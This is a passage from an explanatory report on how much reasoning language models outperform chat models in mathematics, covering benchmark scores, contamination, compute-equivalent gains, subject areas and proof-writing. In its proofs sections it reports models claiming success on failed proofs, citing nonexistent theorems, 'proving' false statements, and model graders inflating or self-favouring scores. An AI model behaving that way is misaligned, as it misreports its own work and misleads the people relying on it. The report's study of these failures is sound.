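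GPT-4o gained little from voting because its right answers were rarely the most common ones, while R1 had less room to improve. The small 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly 28 points, reaching 83.3%, which matched o1's voted score and exceeded R1's single-attempt score of 79.8%. The small model trails R1 by 24 points when both get one attempt, so comparing its voted score with R1's single-attempt score would wrongly suggest that it is the better model.

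Other selection methods can raise the score further. OpenAI had o1 answer each AIME 2024 problem 1,000 times and used a second model, trained to score answers, to choose among them. This raised o1's score to 93%. Because that result took two models and 1,000 attempts per problem, it isn't comparable to a chat model's score from a single attempt.

Running code also helps on the AIME, where a short program can sometimes find the answer by trying every case. The next table shows the effect on AIME 2025. The scores come from OpenAI, except the tool-free scores for gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. Those scores come from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new contests.

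| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| o4-mini | 92.7 | 99.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.0 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.2 | 98.7 |

Tools added 7 to 10 points to each model's score, although the two gpt-oss comparisons mix results from different testers. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini scored 100% with both Python and a vote among eight answers. A fair comparison still sets GPT-4.1's 46.4% against the 88.9% or 92.7% that the reasoning models scored on one attempt without tools.

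### Contests the models had not seen

A model that has seen a problem in training may recall the answer without working it out. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of such contamination in AIME 2024 for most leading models, and they consider the exam unsuitable for measuring what models can do. They also describe how developers can use a test's scores to choose settings or pick the best version of a model. This favours settings and versions that happen to do well on that test, even if the model never sees the questions.

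DeepSeek's development of R1 may have been open to this indirect kind of contamination. The R1 paper's supplement says the team used the AIME as its main validation set, the test it checked when deciding what to try next. R1's scores on AIME 2024 could therefore slightly overstate its ability.

DeepSeek tested R1 on two later exams to see how well it did on newer problems. The AMC 12 is an American multiple-choice contest with a maximum score of 150. Students who do well on it qualify for the AIME. To advance to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, they needed a combined index (the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score) of at least 251.5.

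| | AMC 12 2024 | AIME 2025 | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human participant | 61.7 | 6.2 of 15 | 123.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 2.0 of 15 | 104.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.3 | 3.3 of 15 | 131.3 |
| o1 | 141.0 | 12.0 of 15 | 261.0 |
| R1 | 143.7 | 11.3 of 15 | 256.7 |

Both reasoning models would have qualified. V3 fell 120 points short of qualifying and scored only slightly above the average participant. GPT-4o scored below that average because it did very badly on the AIME.

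The AIME is the cleaner test because it took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The AMC 12 took place in November 2024, so R1's training data could have included some discussion of its problems.

R1's lead over V3 grew from about 41 points to about 53 on the new AIME, with R1's score falling from 79.8% to 75% and V3's from 39.2% to 22%. The new exam doesn't seem to have been unusually hard, since human participants averaged 41%, compared with 37.8% the year before. Fifteen problems are too few to show that the gap really widened, but memory probably doesn't explain most of the lead, because a lead based on remembered answers should have shrunk on new problems.

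The reasoning model also did better in a smaller matched pair. On AIME 2025, held six months after Qwen2-Math-7B came out, the version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scored 18.1% and the chat version scored 4.6%. That 13.5-point lead is nearly as large as the 14.4-point lead on AIME 2024.

DeepSeek also assembled 366 problems from 93 contests held in 2024, including olympiads and the tests that countries use to select their teams. R1 solved 61.8% of them and GPT-4o solved 24.7%. These contests predate R1's release, so their problems are less likely than those of AIME 2025 to be absent from its training data, but many of the contests are far less well known than the AIME. Voting among 16 answers barely improved GPT-4o's score on this set, although the 16 answers together used more tokens than one answer from R1.

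MathArena extends this kind of test to many more models. Balunovic and colleagues test models on a contest soon after it takes place, before the problems can enter training data, and average four attempts at each problem. They leave out chat models because these consistently score lower than reasoning models. The project therefore supports the claim that reasoning models do better, but it can't show by how much.

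On AIME 2025, the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%, and GPT-5 scored 95.0%. On HMMT, the figures were 66.8% and 88.3%. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both contests, so its scores lack the protection the project was designed to provide. The same is true of any model released after a contest, and the public leaderboard marks such cases with a warning.

MathArena's HMMT figure for GPT-5 is five points below OpenAI's 93.3%, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N is the number of answers. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, N is 120, so the standard error is about 2.9 points and the 95% range is nearly six points either way.

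### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models can be switched between thinking at length and answering directly, so their two modes form a matched pair for comparison. With the thinking phase off, the model may still write out some reasoning in its answer.

Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family this way in *NeuReasoner*. Qwen3 dates from 2025 and newer models have overtaken it, but these are among the most recent published scores for a single model in both modes. Each figure is an average over at least three runs, followed by its standard error. "AMC" here means a set of past problems from the American contests, scored as a percentage.

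| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 25.6 ± 1.1 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 59.8 ± 0.8 | 87.6 ± 1.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 72.3 ± 0.1 | 80.1 ± 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 ± 1.9 | 63.3 ± 3.3 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC | 69.5 ± 1.5 | 86.3 ± 2.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 73.7 ± 0.4 | 79.7 ± 0.8 | 6.0 |

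Both models scored higher on all three tests with thinking on, and both gained most on the AIME, as DeepSeek's pair did. With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its AIME score and scored far higher than the larger model did with thinking off.

Two of the results look odd, though. With thinking on, the larger model scored 11 points lower than the smaller one on AIME 2024, although it scored higher on all three tests with thinking off. Neither model scored above 81% on MATH-500, while the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 94.3%. Strict answer matching or a limit on answer length could produce such low scores. A length limit would probably hurt the longer thinking-mode answers more, in which case the true gains could be larger than the table shows. The standard errors do not account for these problems because they measure only variation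 between runs.

Javadov and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of thinking without the thinking mode. Their method, NeuReasoner, calls the same model repeatedly with different prompts, for instance to break a problem down or check a proposed answer. On AIME 2024, it raised the larger model to about 69%, almost six points above its thinking mode, but the smaller model reached only 29.2%, 45 points below its thinking mode. NeuReasoner could run Python in the mathematics tests, so the larger model's result may be due as much to Python as to the prompts. AIME 2024 is also the exam that MathArena found to be contaminated, although this matters less when both scores come from the same model.

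### Tests that no longer separate the best models

AIME 2025 can still show a large difference between thinking on and off, or between a reasoning model and GPT-4.1, but it is little use for ranking the strongest reasoning models because they score near the maximum. The Decoder reported that OpenAI described o4-mini's 99.5% with Python as approaching saturation in April 2025. Four months later, GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools, missing fewer than two of the thirty problems on average.

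GSM8K and MATH had reached this point earlier, and Balunovic and colleagues left out the popular Kangaroo contest because models had already saturated it. Less famous university-run contests took longer to saturate. Among the 12 models in their main results, scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 83.3% to 95.0%, while scores on CMIMC, a contest run at Carnegie Mellon University, ranged from 58.1% to 90.0%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME 2025 but had the lowest score on CMIMC, so two models with similar AIME scores can differ widely on harder problems.

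The top three models averaged 91.3%, 90.6% and 90.4% over four contests. With 520 answers per model, each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is larger than the gap between first and third place.

Saturation also distorts the measured advantage of reasoning. Once reasoning models score near 100%, any progress by chat models narrows the gap in points, even if reasoning models are improving just as fast on problems the test doesn't include.

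### The gain expressed as training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests, so Epoch AI tried to express the gain as an amount of training. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is an estimate of how many times more training computation a chat model would have needed to match the reasoning model.

The calculation begins with chat models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, whose training compute and test scores are known or can be estimated. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to these points. In its simplest form, the curve is

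accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log C))

where C is the training compute and the fit determines a and b. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. The next step is to find the point on the curve where accuracy equals the reasoning model's score. If the compute at that point is C*, then

compute-equivalent gain = C* / C_chat

where C_chat is the compute that went into training the chat model.

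Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine. A chat model on the curve scores 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and its reasoning counterpart scores 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The reasoning model's odds are nine times as high, so the compute-equivalent gain is ten.

Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. It repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam in the style of the AIME, for several OpenAI models and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates mostly fell within a wide range, from 1 (no benefit) to 100, with a central value of about 10.

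At the central value, the gain is large for the extra training compute it required. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their chat counterparts. It also thinks the gain on these tests is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without its "extended thinking" mode, so Epoch AI used it to estimate the separate effects of reasoning training and longer thinking. It attributed the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 without extended thinking to reasoning training, and the further improvement with extended thinking to longer thinking. By this estimate, the two contributed roughly equally. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

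This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking differs from 3.5 only in its reasoning training. Anthropic described the model as an upgraded version of 3.5, and the upgrade may have included other changes. The effects of training and extended thinking also overlap, because Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even without extended thinking. Some of the apparent effect of training therefore came with longer answers. Extended thinking then multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. A different limit on thinking would have changed both the split and the total.

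Epoch AI lists several further weaknesses:

- The curve ignores other improvements in training methods. Newer chat models get more out of the same compute, which changes the fitted curve and could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.
- There are few data points, and contamination may have affected some of the scores.
- The pairs are partly guesswork. If o3 grew out of GPT-4.1, for example, then GPT-4o is the wrong model to compare it with.
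- The method could not cover most other families. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good fit, and Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Gemini.

The shape of the curve also makes the estimate less reliable on saturated tests. In the constructed example, improving from 50% to 53% corresponds to about 1.13 times the compute, while improving from 95% to 98% corresponds to about 2.7 times. One or two lucky answers on a short exam can therefore change the estimate considerably when scores are near the top.

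The estimates also vary from test to test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH. Epoch AI compared reasoning and chat models on all the tests in its collection and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suggests that mathematics benefits more because answers are easy to check, which gives training a clear signal, and because AI companies have put so much effort into it.

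## Which areas and levels of mathematics gain most?

Reasoning models have gained most over chat models on hard contest problems with a numerical answer, especially in algebra and number theory. Gains in geometry and combinatorics have usually been smaller, though how much smaller depends on the models compared and how the gain is measured. A problem's difficulty affects the gain at least as much as its subject. Chat models already do well on easy problems, which leaves little room for improvement, and both kinds of model may fail on very hard ones.

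### Eight areas of contest mathematics

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives R1's and GPT-4o's scores by area on the 366 contest problems from 2024. The last three columns are calculated from those scores.

| Area | GPT-4o | R1 | Gain in points | R1's score divided by GPT-4o's | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 19.0 | 70.9 | 51.9 | 3.7 | 64% |
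| Number theory | 26.5 | 72.6 | 46.1 | 2.7 | 63% |
| Geometry | 13.5 | 59.2 | 45.7 | 4.4 | 53% |
| Functional equations | 32.3 | 73.4 | 41.1 | 2.3 | 61% |
| Inequalities | 26.6 | 65.4 | 38.8 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Polynomials | 1.2 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 32 | 37% |
| Combinatorics | 14.9 | 48.4 | 33.5 | 3.2 | 39% |
| Combinatorial geometry | 4.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 10% |

The areas rank very differently depending on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Number theory ranks second by points but sixth by ratio. Polynomials rank sixth by points but first by ratio, at 32, because GPT-4o solved only 1.2% of the polynomial problems. If it had solved 2.4%, the ratio would have halved, while the gain in points would have dropped by only 1.2.

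Combinatorial geometry, which covers questions such as how many points or regions an arrangement can have, showed the smallest gain, both in percentage points and in reduction of errors. R1 solved only about one in seven of these problems.

The breakdown does not include the number of problems in each area, and some areas may be very small. It is also hard to reconcile with the overall scores. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the whole set but scored higher than that in only three of the eight areas, so the areas may overlap or leave out some problems.

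R1 and GPT-4o also have different base models. DeepSeek's base may have been better at algebra, say, before any reasoning training began.

### Closer comparisons on the same problems

Balunovic and colleagues sorted their contest problems into four areas by hand, which allows some better-matched comparisons. The table covers AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking are Google's chat and reasoning versions of what appears to be one model.

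| Area | Problems | GPT-4o to o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash to Flash Thinking | V3 to R1, smallest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 16 | 4.7 to 67.2 (+62.5) | 20.3 to 65.6 (+45.3) | +37.5 |
| Number theory | 10 | 27.5 to 75.0 (+47.5) | 30.0 to 70.0 (+40.0) | +37.5 |
| Combinatorics | 19 | 0.0 to 61.8 (+61.8) | 5.3 to 21.1 (+15.8) | +23.7 |
| Geometry | 19 | 10.5 to 59.2 (+48.7) | 26.3 to 40.8 (+14.5) | +19.7 |

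The last column compares V3 and R1, which share a base model. R1's published scores by area also include BRUMO, an easier contest from Brown University on which V3 was not tested. To remove BRUMO, the calculation subtracts all of its problems from R1's correct answers, as if R1 had solved every one. R1 actually scored 80.8% on BRUMO, so its true gains were larger in at least some areas.

Algebra gained most or tied for most in all three model pairs. Gains in combinatorics varied far more. o1 beat GPT-4o by 62 points there, while Flash Thinking beat Flash by only 16.

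Geometry gained less partly because V3 was already better at it, solving 28.9% of the geometry problems, compared with 17.2% of the algebra and 3.9% of the combinatorics.

With so few problems, the gains for the first two pairs have standard errors of roughly 5 to 10 points. The difference between o1's gains in algebra and geometry could therefore be chance, but the 30-point difference between Flash Thinking's gains in algebra and combinatorics is probably too large to be.

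### The larger Omni-MATH collection

Omni-MATH's 4,428 competition problems are better suited to comparing areas. *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) used them to test GPT-4o and two small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Newer models have replaced all three. A separate model, Omni-Judge, graded the answers. It agrees with GPT-4o's grading about 92% of the time, so some grading errors are likely.

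GPT-4o scored between 20% and 30% in each of the six areas: algebra, applied mathematics, calculus, discrete mathematics, geometry and number theory. o1-mini scored between 40% and 60%. o3-mini scored at least 50% in every area at medium effort. High effort added about four points on average and raised its scores in algebra and calculus above 80%, at least 50 points higher than GPT-4o's. Discrete mathematics, which includes combinatorics and graph theory, was the outlier for every model.

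*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested four chat models and five reasoning models on the same collection. The reasoning models gained most in number theory and algebra and slightly less in geometry and discrete mathematics. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that all the models it compared scored lower in geometry and discrete mathematics.

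### How the gain changes with difficulty

A simple model shows why gains in points are usually largest on moderately hard problems. Suppose that reasoning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor m on every problem. If a chat model solves a problem with probability p, the reasoning model solves it with probability

p′ = mp / (1 − p + mp)

The gain, p′ − p, is largest when p = 1/(1 + √m). If m is 9, the gain peaks at 50 percentage points when p is 25%. It is only about 4 points when p is 95%, and about 7 when p is 1%.

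The scores of V3 and R1 roughly fit this idea. R1's odds of a correct answer were 6.1 times V3's on AIME 2024, 4.9 times on the Chinese olympiad, 3.9 times on MATH-500 and 2.7 times on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. The largest ratio is just over twice the smallest, so R1's advantage varies much less between levels when measured in odds than in percentage points.

Large chat models already solve most school word problems, so reasoning adds little. The same problems can be hard enough for small models that reasoning clearly helps.

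Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) showed this in a controlled experiment in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*. They had one large Qwen3 model answer 1.6 million prompts twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other. The prompts, the Qwen3 model and the base models were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the style of the answers.

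Reasoning helped substantially on both GSM8K and AIME. On mathematics tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning matched or nearly matched a 14-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers.

As Boizard's team raised the share of reasoning examples in the training data, accuracy kept rising on open-ended mathematics questions but levelled off on multiple-choice ones once the share reached 75%. This may help explain why, by the odds measure, R1 gained less on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, than on MATH-500, even though V3 scored lower on MMLU-Pro.

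A test can also be too hard to show any benefit from longer thinking. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, describes FrontierMath scores as indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, when models like o3-mini were current. A comparison of chat and reasoning models on FrontierMath in early 2025 would have found almost no gain, however much reasoning helped on the AIME.

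As models improve, the largest gain from longer thinking shifts to harder mathematics. R1 scored far higher than V3 on the AIME. GPT-4.1 is a stronger chat model than V3, and o3's lead over it was about ten points larger on the harder HMMT than on the AIME.

Reasoning models also use more tokens on harder problems. On the 366 contest problems, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on the simplest and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o averaged 711 output tokens. On Omni-MATH, Balachandran and colleagues found that chat models wrote about the same amount at every difficulty level, and that their accuracy fell more steeply than the reasoning models' as problems got harder.

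Ballon and colleagues divided the same problems into four tiers of difficulty and found a less regular pattern, with GPT-4o doing better on the hardest tier than on the two middle ones. Omni-MATH's difficulty labels may partly explain this. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that the labels are noisy and that the levels contain unequal amounts of data. The broad decline with difficulty is more reliable than small differences between neighbouring levels.

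How much the subject matters also depends on difficulty. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) introduced OlymMATH, a benchmark with an easy set about as hard as the AIME and a much harder one. On the easy set, o3-mini at high effort scored 97.1% in number theory and 89.2% in combinatorics, a gap of about 8 points. On the hard set, it scored 49.5% and 17.0%, a gap of more than 32 points. A model may therefore seem similarly strong in every area when tested only on easier problems.

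### University and applied mathematics

There is less evidence outside school contests. Omni-MATH includes calculus and applied mathematics, where reasoning models did well, but these are competition problems and may not resemble university coursework.

MMLU-Pro also allows a comparison of V3 and R1 in other subjects that use mathematics.

| Subject | V3 | R1 | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
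|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 65.0 | 81.1 | 16.1 | 46% |
| Physics | 79.7 | 89.5 | 9.8 | 48% |
| Chemistry | 80.1 | 89.8 | 9.7 | 49% |
| Mathematics | 84.2 | 93.5 | 9.3 | 59% |
| Biology | 88.1 | 90.7 | 2.6 | 22% |

Engineering gained the most points because V3 had the most room to improve there, while errors fell proportionally most in mathematics. Biology, which usually needs less calculation, gained little on either measure.

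Xiang, Zhao and Zhang found a similar divide when they compared models across 30 sub-disciplines in six scientific domains. Reasoning models did much better in mathematics and physics, while chat models remained competitive on factual or observational questions in subjects such as biology and geography. But calculation cannot fully explain the divide, because R1 also beat V3 by 11.6 points on MMLU-Pro's law questions.

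Recent scores on research mathematics are high, but they come without a chat model for comparison, so they don't show how much of the performance comes from reasoning. ArXivMath, part of the MathArena project, takes questions with definite answers from the abstracts of new papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's May report, gives the reasoning model GPT-5.5 a score of 74.1%. On the June edition it scored 83.6%, according to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which reproduces MathArena's later results.

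### Why geometry and combinatorics lag

Balunovic and colleagues observed that models struggle to visualise constructions or to argue from the properties of a figure. In most correct solutions, the models put the figure on coordinates and calculate. This method works even for weak models on simpler problems, which may explain why chat models start out relatively well in geometry.

Coordinate methods in geometry seem to be less effective on harder problems, where stronger models make most of their remaining errors. Across the four contests in MathArena's 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 100% in algebra, 94.0% in number theory and 91.3% in combinatorics, but 81.1% in geometry.

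Tests with pictures offer some support for this explanation. The Kangaroo contest for middle-school students is much easier for people than the AIME, yet *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models often make mistakes when a Kangaroo problem requires reasoning directly about the image instead of first turning it into words. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on the contest and GPT-5.5 scored 94.9%. But models receive AIME and HMMT problems as text, so trouble reading pictures cannot directly explain their mistakes there. The evidence for the explanation comes from reading what models wrote, and no experiment here changed a model's ability to visualise and measured the effect.

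A common explanation for gains in combinatorics is that a solution may require checking many cases without missing one. Ballon and colleagues found that models used especially many reasoning tokens on discrete mathematics, and took this as a sign of heavier combinatorial or multi-step work. But a model may also write more because it is stuck, so token counts alone are weak evidence.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that finding the right idea is often the harder part. In *MathDuels*, a benchmark of AI-written problems, many of the difficult discrete problems are short and finite, but their statements do not reveal the structure needed to solve them. In *ComBench*, a set of 100 olympiad-level combinatorics problems, the hardest ones are about whether an object exists or how to construct it. A construction may take only a few lines once somebody has thought of it.

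Constructing an object and proving a claim also seem to be partly separate skills. On ComBench, the model Kimi-K2.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on problems that mainly needed an argument, but better on construction problems when only the best of each model's four attempts counted.

Algebra and number theory may benefit more because a long calculation gives a model many chances to catch its own mistakes. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) examined small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o mark faults in the models' reasoning, such as an invalid inference, and counted how often a response with a fault still reached the right answer. On MATH-500, 40.8% of the reasoning models' faulty responses did, compared with 17.8% of the chat models'. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the chat models did better, at 24.5% compared with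 11.1%.

This shows that the ability to recover depends on the task, although Nyandwi and colleagues did not compare areas of mathematics. Their list of faults also includes lucky guesses (correct answers reached by wrong reasoning), so some apparent recoveries may involve no correction.

Some areas may also have too few training problems with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training for this reason, and according to the supplement, automatic grading with a language model works well for short, definite answers but poorly for open-ended ones. Olympiad problems in geometry and combinatorics often require proofs, so models may get less practice in those areas.

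The evidence for this is weak. Geometry problems on the AIME have whole-number answers, like the algebra problems. The difficult discrete problems in *MathDuels* were also easy to verify, and models still did worse on them than on problems from any other area. A proper test would vary the number of training problems from each area while keeping everything else the same.

### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

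The gaps have almost disappeared on the contests used in the earlier comparisons. In MathArena's results as of 18 September 2026, reproduced in *TCSAlgBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026, so neither model had a weak area on that exam. On HMMT February 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.5%. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to two wrong answers out of 132 (33 problems with four attempts at each).

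Combinatorics remains difficult at higher levels. In *MathDuels*, published in April 2026, models averaged 82.5% in discrete mathematics and 92.2% in probability and statistics, the easiest area. The ranking depends partly on which problems the AI systems could write. Many of the probability questions reduced to familiar templates, and correct problems were often harder to write in technical subjects such as topology.

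*ComBench* found a larger shortfall in June. The strongest model it tested averaged 65.4%, or 75.3% when only the best of four attempts counted. Those scores are not directly comparable with R1's 48.4% on DeepSeek's combinatorics problems, because ComBench also grades the written argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after both studies, so the best current scores may be higher.

The evidence on hard geometry is less clear. GPT-5 was weak at it in 2025, but GPT-5.5 has since scored 98% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. That score makes a serious weakness in any area the exam covered unlikely, but six problems are too few to compare areas.

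## Does the advantage extend to proofs and research problems?

GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires written proofs. Most reasoning models scored below 5% on the 2025 USAMO, including some that did well on the AIME. Since then, AI systems have resolved hundreds of open problems. These systems all reason at length, but hardly any of the evidence includes a chat model for comparison. The evidence shows that reasoning systems can now write proofs, but not how much of that ability comes from the long reasoning.

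### Why a correct answer is weaker evidence than a proof

A model can reach a correct answer using a false rule. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle, two points divide the disc into 2 regions, three points into 4, and four points into 8. A model asked about five points may extend the doubling pattern and answer 16, which is correct, but the pattern fails at six points, which give 31 regions. A program that checks only the answer for five points would accept the model's response, while a person grading it as a proof would reject it because it doesn't explain why the number of regions should double.

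How much a correct answer reveals depends on how often bad arguments lead to one. Suppose that a share r of a model's attempts are sound, and that an unsound attempt still reaches the right answer with probability g. The share of correct answers that rest on a sound argument is then

r / (r + (1 − r)g)

If 20% of unsound attempts still reach the correct answer and half of all attempts are sound, about 83% of correct answers come from sound arguments. If only 5% of attempts are sound, as might happen on a hard problem, the figure drops to 21%.

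Training that rewards final answers has the same weakness. In the second case, almost four-fifths of the rewarded attempts are unsound, and training makes them more likely along with the sound ones. The reward still favours sound reasoning to some extent, because a sound argument always earns it and an unsound one only sometimes does. But filling a gap in an argument does not increase the reward if the answer is already right.

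### The 2025 USA olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models could write full proofs. Eleven models attempted each of the six USAMO 2025 problems four times. The researchers asked the models to show every step and told them that human judges would grade the result. Four graders with national olympiad experience marked the solutions, two for each problem. Each problem was worth seven points, for a total of 42.

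The team also had several models grade the same solutions, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows average scores for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
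| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The best model earned 30% of the points, and seven of the eleven models each earned less than 5%. Those seven produced 168 solutions, one of which got full marks. The other four earned nearly all their points on problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score by a model released before the exam at just under 5%, while Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems became public.

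The same models did far better on the AIME. o4-mini scored 92.7% on AIME 2025 but 19% on the USAMO, and the original R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 but 5% on the USAMO. USAMO problems are also harder, so the need for a proof explains only part of the drop.

Most errors were in the logic, and the models' algebra and arithmetic were generally good. Models skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. They often tried the same wrong strategy on all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that the graders could not find, and did so in all four of its attempts at problem 6.

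Some habits seemed to come from training on final answers. Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem required only a proof. On problem 5, QwQ, a small model, correctly worked out that the solutions were all the even numbers, then gave only 2 as its final answer.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models almost always wrote that they had succeeded, though in two attempts o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

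Petrov and colleagues suggested that methods such as GRPO might not be enough for work that needs this much precision. More thinking was evidently not enough at the time. The OpenAI models ran at high effort, yet o1-pro averaged 1.2 points in a run that cost $228, by far the most expensive of the eleven. But R1's score rose from 2.0 to 12.6 with its May update, so the low scores did not show a fixed limit of reasoning models.

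### From gold medals to perfect scores

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company had used an experimental reasoning model under the same rules as human contestants. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

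The best publicly available models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the same problems scored slightly under 40%, compared with 83% for the two companies' systems.

Even so, the result may have been a smaller advance than it appeared. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that in March 2025 models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many USAMO problems, and that small improvements would probably be enough to get them there. On this view, Google's Deep Think system realised potential that earlier models already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the IMO, solved one of the IMO problems when graded on the best of four attempts.

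One likely reason for the later progress is that models became better at judging proofs. In Petrov's test, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated some scores by a factor of up to 22. o4-mini came closer to the human graders but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* used GPT-5.4 to grade solutions to USAMO 2026. GPT-5.4 gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%, the same scores they received after human review. It gave its own solutions 95.8%, compared with 95.2% from the humans.

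A model that can grade proofs reliably could also provide rewards for them in training. DeepSeek had no automatic way to do this for R1. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it trained its IMO model, but Epoch AI says the work included general techniques for improving models on tasks that are hard to verify.

By 2026, the best models wrote olympiad proofs almost without error. The next table shows results from *Beyond Benchmarks*, published in May. All scores are percentages.

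| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | Not "proving" false statements | Research proofs in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 13.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 | – |

Final-answer scores still predicted proof scores poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but trailed it by 21 points on the USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof contests are too small to rank models reliably.

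The third column of scores comes from BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove statements taken from the abstracts of recent papers and altered to make them false. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or said that it could not prove it. GPT-5.4 passed only 38% of the time, despite scoring 95% on the USAMO. Most models still tended to present a proof whether or not they had one, as Petrov and colleagues had found a year earlier.

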